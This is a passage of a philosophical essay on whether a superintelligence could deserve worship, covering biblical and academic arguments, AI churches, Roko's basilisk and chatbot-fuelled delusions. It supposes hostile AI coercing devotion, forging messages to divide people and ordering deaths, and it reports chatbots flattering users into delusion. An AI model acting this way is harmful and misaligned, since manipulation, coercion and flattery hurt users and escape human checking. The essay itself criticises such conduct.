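Job wants a judge, Norea calls on a God above the rulers, and Roth hopes that God will improve. Job's lawsuit, Norea's shout and Roth's protest all lose much of their purpose if there is nobody to hear them. Ana has to ask what she would have left if the superintelligence didn't care and nobody stood above it.

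People would have the usual reason to resist an indifferent or cruel superintelligence as long as resistance might work. A superintelligence isn't all-powerful, so people might sometimes stop or delay its plans, such as draining a marsh or building a road. If resistance had no chance of working, some people would still find meaning in it, as a prisoner might in refusing to sing the guards' anthem. That seems reasonable if only the prisoner is punished, but it is harder to defend if the guards punish the other prisoners too.

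Bearing witness needs only a reader, not a judge. Job wishes someone would cut his words into rock with an iron pen, so that they would last for ever. Ana could write down what lived in the east marsh before the superintelligence drained it, and her great-granddaughter could learn what the estuary used to be like. If the superintelligence destroyed every record, nobody could read Ana's list, but she might still want to get it right, because the birds had been there and somebody ought to say so.

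Human relationships don't need the backing of a higher power. If Greenstein is right, Job ends by turning from God to pity his fellow human beings, and Russell and Epicurus thought that people could be good to one another without divine help. An indifferent superintelligence might leave friendships alone because it had no use for them.

A hostile power might turn people against each other. Job complains that God has turned his relatives, his servants and his wife against him. A machine that could forge a voice or a letter could do the same to Ana and her neighbour, so they would be wise to talk face to face in the kitchen. If it took her neighbour's house and family, Ana could still sit with him for a week, as Job's friends did, without trying to explain his suffering as they later did.

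## When does a power deserve worship?

When God speaks from the whirlwind, Job puts his hand over his mouth. Ana might be just as speechless if her superintelligence showed her everything it could do. Her silence wouldn't mean it deserved worship, because power alone can silence people, as it does in an earthquake.

Worship is easy to confuse with attitudes that often accompany it. Ana doesn't worship the spring tide that awes her, the farmer's dog she fears, the neighbour she is grateful to for driving her to hospital, or the traffic wardens she obeys. She also doesn't worship the old schoolteacher who taught her about birds, though she reveres him, meaning that she respects him and feels humble beside him.

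Bayne and Nagasawa (2006), in *The grounds of worship*, doubt that anyone can define worship exactly. Worshippers typically feel awe, reverence and often love, and they regard what they worship as holy and morally better than themselves. But devil worshippers presumably don't think the devil is morally better than they are, so perhaps they don't really worship him. The ancient Pythagoreans supposedly worshipped numbers, but Bayne and Nagasawa suspect that this is impossible, because people can worship only something they regard as an agent. A superintelligence would at least meet that condition.

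### A tiger or a ghost

The German theologian Rudolf Otto tried to isolate the feeling at the centre of religion in *The Idea of the Holy* (1917). He called this feeling "numinous" and described its object as a mystery that both terrifies and fascinates. C. S. Lewis later explained this kind of terror by comparing the fear of a tiger in the next room with the fear of a ghost. People fear the tiger because of what it may do to them, but that isn't the main reason they fear the ghost.

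Otto thought Schleiermacher was nearly right to describe religious experience as a feeling of absolute dependence, but wrong to begin with people's awareness of their own condition. Otto held that people first sense something overwhelming outside themselves and then feel like nothing beside it. His example was Abraham, who calls himself "dust and ashes" while talking to God.

A superintelligence might frighten people in both of Lewis's ways, since it could hurt them and its mind might seem uncanny. But a numinous feeling can be a mistake. Organ music in a dark cathedral can make an atheist shiver, and a superintelligence that wanted devotion could find out which music and voice best produced that feeling in Ana.

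### Abraham obeys and Abraham bargains

In *God and Moral Autonomy*, the philosopher James Rachels thinks awe explains little about worship. *King Lear* can fill people with awe, and the Black Death was terrifying and mysterious, but nobody worships either. He compares worship to the ceremony that installs an English prince, in which the prince kneels, the queen crowns him, and he swears loyalty to her. The ceremony could use different gestures, such as the queen breaking an egg into his palm, as long as everyone understood that he was accepting the role of a prince. Someone who worships God accepts the role of God's child, and Rachels thinks this role commits them to obeying God over everyone else and over their own conscience.

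In Genesis, God tells Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham prepares to do it until God stops him. But when God plans to destroy Sodom, Abraham argues. He gets God to agree to spare the city if it contains fifty good people, then bargains him down to ten. Rachels thinks Abraham acted as a worshipper must when he obeyed, but stepped out of that role when he bargained.

He concludes that nothing could deserve worship, because a moral agent has to do what she judges to be right, and worship requires her to give that up. God would have to deserve worship, so he also concludes that there can't be a God.

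One reply is that a perfectly good God would command only what is right, so the worshipper loses nothing by obeying. Rachels answers that people can't recognise a being as God without first judging whether its commands are right. If a command looks wrong by their best judgement, they have good reason to deny that the being who gave it is God. Other believers reply that human consciences are too corrupt to trust. Rachels says that even these believers have made one moral judgement of their own, that people ought to do whatever God commands.

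Quinn (1975) argues in *Religious Obedience and Moral Autonomy* that Rachels's argument is unsound. One weakness is that Rachels's own answer seems to let the worshipper keep her moral judgement, since she must use it to decide whether God deserves worship. She can trust God as long as she has reason to think God is good, and if a voice tells her to kill her son, she can conclude that it isn't God's. Rachels could say that obedience with this condition isn't worship, but that would exclude a great many devout people, and Abraham doesn't seem to have stopped worshipping God when he bargained with him over Sodom.

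Ana can't avoid the problem this way, because her superintelligence really could give a cruel command. A promise to obey it whatever it said would commit her to being cruel whenever it told her to be.

Ana could still take the superintelligence's advice. Rachels allows people to follow someone blindly when they lack the knowledge, experience or time to judge for themselves. But a superintelligence would know more than Ana about nearly everything, so this exception could grow to cover her whole life. She would be sensible to let it choose her pills, but she would know enough to refuse if it told her to report her neighbour for complaining about it.

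### What could make worship a duty?

Most believers think that people *ought* to worship God, not merely that it would be reasonable. Bayne and Nagasawa illustrate the difference with Michelangelo's *David*. It is reasonable to admire the statue, but nobody has a duty to admire it. Bayne and Nagasawa look for something about God that would make worship a duty, and they find a problem with every candidate they consider.

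The view that people owe God worship because God created them faces several objections. It implies that a being God hadn't created would owe God no worship, which most believers would reject. It is also unclear that creating people benefits them, since otherwise they wouldn't have been worse off; they wouldn't have existed. Some people are so miserable that they curse the day they were born. And if people owe worship to whoever gave them life, they would seem to owe their parents some. Believers can answer that God keeps everything, including parents, in existence, but Bayne and Nagasawa think this still reduces worship to gratitude.

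If making someone did earn worship, a superintelligence would owe it to its engineers.

Crowe (2007), in *Reasons for worship*, points to a benefit greater than existence. Christians believe that God became human and died to save people, so that they could share in God's own life. Sharing in that life is plainly good, even if existence may be a doubtful gift for some. Crowe follows Aquinas in treating religion as a part of justice, because it gives God what people owe him. He also argues that people have a reason to worship God because God commands it.

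Bayne and Nagasawa replied the same year that they found these proposals no more persuasive than the others. The proposals are open to doubt. A woman whom a firefighter carries out of a burning house may owe him more than she can ever give back, but she doesn't owe him worship. Being rescued from something worse would increase what she owes, but it isn't obvious that she would then owe worship. A command also doesn't create a duty unless the one who gives it already has the right to command.

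People might not owe a superintelligence even gratitude for the good it did them. Suppose waste heat from its data centre keeps Ana's cottage warm all winter. She would be glad of the warmth, but it would only be a by-product of running the machine. Seneca thought that a benefit lies in the giver's intention, and an indifferent superintelligence has no kind intentions towards her. If a friendly one cured her grandson because it cared about him, she would have reason to thank it, but she could do that without worshipping it.

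God's greatness might be a better basis for a duty to worship. Bayne and Nagasawa say that worshipping God for power or knowledge "seems to smack of fascism". They find moral perfection less objectionable, but most of us know people who are morally better than we are, and we try to be like them without worshipping them. Crowe answers that God's goodness is different in kind from human goodness. He borrows a comparison between a candle flame and the sun from Origen, an early Christian theologian. The sun is so much brighter, he says, that its brightness is no longer the same property, so we can't infer how to treat God from how we treat good people.

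But Mill would refuse to call such a God good, and people would then need some other reason to think that God deserves worship.

*Worship and threshold obligations* defends greatness as a reason for worship more simply, with the idea that a duty may begin only at a certain level. People on very low incomes, for example, owe no income tax. Perhaps everyone likewise owes worship to a perfect being but none to a fairly excellent one.

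If a being must be perfect to deserve worship, no machine could deserve it, because every machine has limits. If the standard is lower, an extremely wise and kind superintelligence might meet it. Believers who think only God deserves worship therefore have a reason to require perfection. A misaligned AI should fail any standard that requires goodness, but it might meet one that requires only power and knowledge.

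People might also need to worship. Augustine wrote that human hearts are restless until they rest in God, so perhaps people ought to worship God for the same reason they ought to eat well. Bayne and Nagasawa object that this might show only that people need to worship something, not God in particular. They also think this need is the wrong motive for worship, like apologising to a friend only to feel better about yourself. Under a superintelligence, a need to worship something could be dangerous, because a lonely person would find it much easier to get an answer from the machine than from God.

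### Murphy on holiness

Bayne and Nagasawa find the appeal to greatness most attractive when it is based on holiness. But holiness is a mysterious property, and if it deserves worship, people would seem to owe worship to holy men and women too.

The American philosopher Mark Murphy tries to explain holiness in *Divine Holiness and Divine Action* (2021). He starts from the terror and fascination that Otto described and asks what would make them the right response. He answers, roughly, that being close to God would be enormously good for people, but they are unfit for it. When Isaiah sees God on a throne in the temple, he cries out that he is a man of unclean lips, and he can't join the angels' praise until one of them touches his mouth with a burning coal. Murphy thinks other things are holy only through their connection with God, which would explain why people don't have to worship saints.

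In an earlier book, *God's Own Ethics* (2017), Murphy argued that God is free to promote people's well-being but isn't required to, and is still supremely worthy of worship. If he is right, a superintelligence's indifference to people wouldn't by itself show that it didn't deserve worship. It would be unworthy because it wasn't perfect, and because closeness to it wouldn't be the greatest good people could have. Ana may feel out of place talking to a machine that is holding a million other conversations, but that feeling doesn't show that the machine is holy, since a person may feel equally out of place at a party full of physicists.

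### The work of their hands

An older objection, shared by Jews, Christians and Muslims, is that worshipping a machine would be idolatry. In Exodus, the Israelites get tired of waiting for Moses to come down from Mount Sinai, so they ask his brother Aaron to make them gods. He melts their gold earrings into a calf, and they bow down to it. Isaiah mocks a man who cuts down a tree, burns half of it to keep warm and bake bread, and carves the rest into a god. In Psalm 115, idols have mouths but can't speak.

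A superintelligence could speak. *Antiqua et nova* (Vatican, 2025), a note on AI that Pope Francis approved, warns that AI may be more seductive than older idols because it can speak, "or at least gives the illusion of doing so". The note refers to the Book of Revelation, where the image of a beast speaks and those who won't worship it die. The Vatican concludes that people who worshipped AI would really be worshipping humanity, and would become slaves to their own work.

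*Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), by the Vatican's International Theological Commission, discusses attempts to transcend human nature through technology. According to Mares (2026), it warns that people who trust technology totally risk replacing the "living God" with a "virtual God". In *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter to the whole Church, Leo XIV (2026) presents God's grace as the authentic way to be "more than human". At the letter's launch, the theologian Anna Rowlands said that popes had already taught that neither the market nor the nation would save people, and that Leo was now warning that "we will not be saved by AI either" (The Catholic Herald, 2026).

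Protestants have similar worries. Evangelical Focus' *Artificial intelligence is not just another resource* quotes a warning to churches that "idols that speak are hard to resist". In *Religion And Rogue AI*, the blogger religionprof (2026) is less concerned about AI rebelling than about people treating "the work of their hands as divine".

Some arguments against idols depend on the idols being weak. The Vatican quotes the Book of Wisdom, which says that a man is better than the objects he worships because he is alive and they never have been, and it calls AI a "pale reflection of humanity". That phrase would be a strange description of a machine that could overpower everyone. But Deuteronomy forbids people to bow down even to the sun, which they didn't make and can't live without. For believers, the main fault in idolatry is giving a created thing what belongs to its creator, and a superintelligence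 would still be created, however clever it became.

Atheists can't use that argument, but they can learn from Aaron's excuse for the golden calf. He tells Moses that he threw the gold into the fire "and out came this calf", as if nobody had made it. People who thought of a superintelligence as divine might also forget that a company had decided to build it, and stop holding the company responsible.

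### Revering a good machine

exapologist, in *A Quick Thought on Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Philosophy*, asks which attitudes towards godlike AIs would be "appropriate, or at least permissible". Reverence seems the best candidate if the machine is reliably good. Suppose a superintelligence had advised Ana's village for fifty years. It had been patient with everyone, admitted its mistakes and given up power whenever people asked. Ana reveres her schoolteacher for less than that, and it would look like prejudice to refuse the machine the same respect only because it runs on chips.

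A religious critic might accept this. Catholics revere saints and insist that they don't worship them, although Bayne and Nagasawa find the difference hard to explain. The greater risk is that people are slow to notice faults in someone they revere. Ana may misname a few birds if she is wrong about her teacher, but a village that is wrong about the superintelligence may lose everything. That is a reason to keep checking the machine, but a good one could still deserve reverence and would presumably want people to check it.

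### Bowing to a dangerous one

A hostile superintelligence might demand devotion and punish people who withheld it. The Bible tells of people who faced similar demands from kings. In the Book of Daniel, Nebuchadnezzar orders everyone to bow to a golden statue or burn in a furnace. Three young Jews reply that God may rescue them, but that they won't bow even if he doesn't. Naaman, a Syrian general in the second Book of Kings, has begun to worship the God of Israel but expects to keep bowing in the temple of another god, Rimmon, because his king leans on his arm when he bows there. He asks the prophet Elisha whether God will forgive this, and Elisha tells him to go in peace.

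Naaman doesn't seem servile. In a 1973 essay, the philosopher Thomas Hill argued that servility is a failure to understand or value one's own moral rights. His example is a wife who always gives way to her husband because she thinks her wishes count for less than his. A woman who gives way only to protect her children, and knows she is entitled to better, isn't servile in this sense. Ana could kneel to the superintelligence every morning to keep her grandson safe and still consider herself its moral equal.

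But pretending is dangerous too. Pascal advised people who wanted to believe in God to start by acting as if they did, taking holy water and having masses said, because belief would follow. Thirty years of kneeling might make Ana believe too. Naaman took two mule-loads of Israelite earth home so that he could worship the God of Israel there. Ana would need something similar, such as a neighbour who knew why she knelt and would tell her if she began to mean it.

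## Who already treats AI as a god?

Nobody has to worship AI yet, but a few people have chosen to, and many more describe it in religious language.

The people said to treat AI as a god have little in common, though news stories often group them together. A man who joins a church devoted to a future AI is worshipping it, or trying to. A woman who asks a chatbot for spiritual guidance may still pray only to God. An executive who calls his product godlike may only be marketing it. A programmer who lies awake worrying that a future AI will punish him fears it but doesn't worship it.

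### A church for a machine that doesn't exist yet

The best-known AI church is Way of the Future. *Prompts and Prayers* (Chereș, Groza and colleagues, 2026) reports that the engineer Anthony Levandowski founded it in 2015. He had worked at Google and made a fortune from self-driving cars. *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, by Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, quotes Levandowski's application to the American tax authorities, in which he said that members would work towards, accept and worship a "Godhead" made from AI.

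Levandowski told Wired magazine in 2017 that an AI god wouldn't make lightning or cause hurricanes, but he asked what else people could call something a billion times smarter than the smartest human. By this definition, the machine would have much of God's knowledge but wouldn't have to be good.

He seems to have seen the problem. In the same interview he asked whether people would rather be the machine's pets or its livestock, and hoped it would treat them as respected elders. His church proposed on its website to keep a record of who had helped the machines take charge peacefully, in case the machines wanted to know who their friends were. This sounds more like a precaution than like the trust al-Ghazali's child has in his mother.

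Levandowski closed the church in February 2021 and gave its remaining money, a little over $172,000, to a civil rights fund. In November 2023 he announced that he was reviving it and that a "couple thousand people" were joining him. That is his own estimate, and joining may have meant only adding a name to a list. He described AIs that would know everything, be everywhere and "maybe help us and guide us", whereas a believer in classical theism would not need to say "maybe" about God.

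Theta Noir, an art and music collective, awaits a benevolent superintelligence it calls MENA. Its members mix ritual with performance, so outsiders can't easily tell how literally they mean it.

Other believers expect technology to fulfill the promises of an older religion. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon Transhumanist, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the coming leap in machine intelligence are "the same thing" in his mind. Epstein presents him as a traditional worshipper who also worships technology. But Cannon distinguishes himself from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who he says thinks God doesn't exist yet. Someone who already has a God can hope that machines will help raise the dead and still not worship the machines.

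### Raptures and digital gods

On 1 December 2026 Elon Musk predicted that someone will inevitably worship AI or a superintelligence, because people worship practically anything and a superintelligence will seem more or less divine. He didn't say that he would worship it or that anyone should. He was talking to Liel Leibovitz on the first episode of *God Coded*, a podcast from Tablet magazine. InfoVaticana's *Elon Musk* (2026) includes video clips of the interview. Levandowski had founded his church eleven years earlier.

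In the same interview, Musk said that Tesla is building its Optimus robots in humanity's image and added, "So I guess, to Optimus, we are the gods", as Giatti reports in *Were humans created in God's image?* He expects some people to worship a superintelligence that people have made, presumably because it will be much more capable than they are.

Religious talk is common in the AI industry. The Christian Post's *Elon Musk says Google co-founder wanted to build AI 'digital god'* (2023) reports the claim in its title, though this is Musk's account of a rival. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has compared starting a technology company to starting a religion. It also quotes an OpenAI researcher on developers who believe that building human-level AI will cause "Literally, a rapture."

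Executives have an obvious financial reason to describe AI as a god, since investors will pay more for that than for a better search engine. But some people in the field have found purpose in trying to build superintelligence. Shullenberger (2026), in *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, recalls that Eliezer Yudkowsky, as a teenager, called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life". He found this meaning in helping to build superintelligence, long before it existed for anyone to depend on. He now thinks building it would probably kill everyone.

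People also use religious phrases in ordinary conversation. The anthropologist Beth Singler studied people who say online that they have been "blessed by the algorithm", for instance when a website shows their video to a large audience. According to Chereș and colleagues' summary of her work, the phrase reflects how some people treat an algorithm's decisions as though they had divine authority. Inken Prohl, a German scholar of religion, has also looked for religious patterns in secular talk about AI.

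Religious language about algorithms is easy to find, but it can be hard to tell what the speaker means by it. A musician who thanks the algorithm may be joking, just as people say "bless you" after a sneeze without thinking about God. But like a farmer praying for rain, she depends for her income on a power she can't see into or control, and religious language may be the easiest way to say so.

### Roko's basilisk

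Some people have feared punishment by a future AI much as others fear hell. In 2010 a user called Roko posted an argument on LessWrong, a discussion forum that Yudkowsky had founded. The argument supposes that a superintelligence will one day do enormous good. More people die for every year it is delayed, so it would want people in the past to have built it sooner. It can't change the past, but if it had a policy of torturing everyone who knew it might exist and didn't help to build it, people who foresaw the policy would have a reason to help now.

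According to this argument, merely hearing about the AI puts you at risk, so people named it Roko's basilisk, after a mythical reptile that kills with a glance. Epstein reports that Yudkowsky banned discussion of it, saying that the post and the debate had "caused actual psychological damage to at least some readers".

Most people who have considered the argument reject it. Once the AI exists, torturing anyone would be wasted effort, because the torture couldn't make the AI exist any sooner. Roko's defenders can answer that a threat only works if the AI would really carry it out. But people today can't check what a machine that hasn't been built would do, so its actual behaviour can't influence them, and it has nothing to gain by being cruel. People can also refuse to give in to blackmail, which leaves a blackmailer with no reason to threaten them.

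Even someone who took the threat seriously wouldn't know what to do about it. If an AI would torture people for not building it, that seems a good reason not to build it. And a different AI might torture everyone who had helped to build the first one. Pascal's argument for betting on God has the same problem, because there are many possible gods and they want different things.

Epstein says the basilisk has a larger and more influential community of believers than Way of the Future. That seems wrong, because far more people have enjoyed discussing the argument than have ever believed it. Those who did believe it seem to have had bad dreams because of it, and nobody has reported that it gave their life meaning.

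### Prayers that get answers

Far more people talk to chatbots than have ever joined an AI church. Bernstein observes in a January 2026 New York Times article, *Could AI be the next Jesus?*, that people who treat AI religiously mostly do it alone. The podcaster Joe Rogan had recently wondered aloud whether Jesus might return as an AI, saying, "It reads your mind, and it loves you."

The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn told Bernstein that the gods of every spiritual tradition can communicate with people. She thinks it almost inevitable that people describe AI in religious terms, because it is another invisible intelligence that communicates with them. Some users clearly value getting an answer. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) quotes someone who turns to a chatbot for faith-based guidance when prayers don't seem to get an immediate answer: "it actually helps, which worries me". Other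 users objected that the Bible tells people what they *need* to hear.

The worried user may still believe in the same god and treat the chatbot more like a priest who is always available. The same goes for two examples that Chereș and colleagues describe: an AI Jesus that a Swiss church installed in 2024, and an AI-powered statue in Malaysia of Mazu, a Chinese sea goddess. A woman who asks the statue a question is presumably addressing Mazu rather than the AI.

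The anthropologist Webb Keane doubts that a chatbot can act as a prophet, because it doesn't deliver hard truths. "I am the only one who gets to initiate the conversation," he told Bernstein. "It is there for me, and it serves me." A chatbot user can also end the conversation by closing the app, whereas God called Moses from a burning bush and gave him a job he tried hard to refuse.

AI agents can also write religious messages without any worshippers. In February 2026 an AI agent on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, invited the others to join its "Church of the Sovereign" and told them that every input is sacred, according to The Christian Post's *4 crazy posts on the new Reddit-style platform for AI agents*. Language models are trained on many sermons, so it isn't surprising that they can write them.

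### Two studies of what people believe

Chereș and colleagues tried to catalogue what people say about AI in religious terms. They searched six Reddit forums, including one for futurists and one for Christians, for posts about AI as a god, AI as a saviour, prophecies about AI, and prayer or ritual involving AI. For each theme they took the thirty top-ranked posts from the relevant forums, with up to ten comments on each, which gave them 2,051 texts. A language model condensed these into 7,857 short statements with a religious or spiritual meaning. A program then repeatedly merged the most similar statements, with the model summarising each merged group, until 29 general narratives remained.

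In some of these narratives AI saves people, for example by preserving their minds after death. Others are prophecies about the moment when machines overtake people, which one user called the "Rapture of the Nerds". Others portray AI as a demon or the Antichrist. Some people claim that God or Satan speaks through ChatGPT.

The results show that people tell these stories but not how many people believe them. Chereș and colleagues searched for phrases such as "worship AI" and "pray to AI", so they were bound to find religious language. That makes the language weak evidence for their claim that they didn't impose a religious framing on users. They also searched for "I ask AI for life advice", which might turn up non-religious questions, such as whether to change jobs. And people who call AI the Antichrist are unlikely to worship it.

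RAND, an American research organisation, analysed 43 cases in which chatbots reinforced users' delusions. Some of the users believed they were in contact with "the universe or a higher power". According to HSToday's *AI-Induced Psychosis Raises New Questions for National Security*, a leading theory is that chatbots and vulnerable users create a feedback loop. For example, a man hints that he has a special mission, the chatbot agrees, and he returns more convinced of it.

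Reports of the RAND research differ on the details. Kiplinger's *A Scary Emerging AI Threat* gives 49 cases instead of 43, and says about half had earlier mental health conditions, whereas HSToday says most did. It is also hard to tell what the chatbots caused. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists in San Francisco, describe one person who became psychotic for the first time, but consider it unclear how often chatbots start an illness rather than worsen one. Before chatbots, some patients believed God was speaking to them through the radio.

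These forty or so cases show that people can feel chosen by a machine that has no purpose for them. The man with the special mission may feel that his life has never mattered more, but he is wrong to think it matters because the machine has a purpose for him. The cases can't show how common such delusions are, and a delusion isn't a religion.

### Tolerance or theocracy

In a 2023 article in The Conversation, the philosopher Neil McArthur welcomed AI religions and predicted that sects devoted to AI would appear within a few years or even months. He pointed out that chatbots seem to know everything, create things almost instantly, offer daily guidance, feel no hunger or pain, and never die. They can also write doctrine, and might even ask for followers.

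He expects these religions to have little hierarchy, because every member can talk to the deity directly. Members would also disagree endlessly, because different chatbots would tell them different things. He recognizes that a chatbot might tell its followers to do something dangerous, and that its designers might exploit them for money or data. But most religious believers are peaceful, and he thinks AI worshippers would find comfort, friends and inspiration for art. He therefore argues that governments should regulate the companies and protect the worshippers, as they protect members of other religions.

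Few organised sects have appeared so far, though McArthur was right that some people would take chatbots for higher beings. He is also right that the law shouldn't punish people for odd beliefs. His list of divine qualities is less convincing, because chatbots are not immortal. Their owners can withdraw them or change their character overnight, a problem no other religion has had with its god. OpenAI replaced a popular model in August 2025, then brought it back for paying customers after users complained.

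Uyar (2024) is more worried about people who would never call AI a god. In *ASI as the New God*, he argues that people might come to think a superintelligence infallible and let it decide everything, an outcome he calls a "technocratic theocracy". He starts with the pocket calculator, whose multiplication nobody checks, even if it costs a dollar and has no brand name. If a superintelligence were right about everything people could check, they might trust it just as much on matters they couldn't check.

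Uyar then imagines a superintelligence that has ended a third world war and prevented a dozen others. One day it names a hundred people who must die tomorrow for the good of future generations. He suggests that some of the public would protest, but others would point to its record.

The machine's record would be evidence that it was good at preventing wars, but not that the hundred people deserved to die or that it still cared about the living. Uyar also claims that believers never see a conflict between God's goodness and the disasters God sends, but Job believed in God and still disputed the justice of his suffering. A public that questioned the machine as Job questioned God would be safer than one that had stopped checking its decisions.

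### What worshippers get from AI

Hardly any of these people live under an AI's control. Chatbot users can quit, and the companies that run the chatbots need them to stay. Members of Way of the Future expect to depend on a superintelligence, but they don't yet. So if AI gives these people meaning, that meaning can't come from surrendering to a power too strong to resist, and their experience is weak evidence about whether such surrender could satisfy anyone.

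Levandowski's followers and the young Yudkowsky seem instead to have found meaning in looking forward to a great event and having a part in bringing it about. That meaning might not outlast the event. The first Christians expected Christ to return soon, and later ones had to learn to live with the delay. People waiting for a superintelligence might have the opposite problem, since it could arrive and leave them with nothing to do.

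Chatbot users get answers and the feeling that something knows them. They mostly lack the company that seems to do monks and churchgoers so much good, because they use the chatbot alone. A nun whose prayers have gone unanswered for years still has her sisters, but many of a chatbot's devotees would have nobody left who shared their faith if it went silent.

They also have poor reasons for thinking that AI is good. Rogan takes a machine's apparent ability to read his mind as a sign of love, but a con artist can seem to read minds too. RAND notes that companies have strong financial incentives to make chatbots more appealing, and chatbots appeal to people partly by flattering them. A chatbot may therefore seem warm only because warmth keeps customers. Levandowski hopes that kindness to the machine will make it kind in return, which might work on a friendly superintelligence but would have no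 effect on an indifferent one.

A superintelligence could answer Ana at three in the morning, when her neighbour is asleep. It would know which of her friends had died and what each used to say to cheer her up. A machine indifferent to her could do this as well as one that loved her, if it wanted her to keep counting birds. But she couldn't close the app, and unlike Keane's chatbot, the machine could start the conversation.
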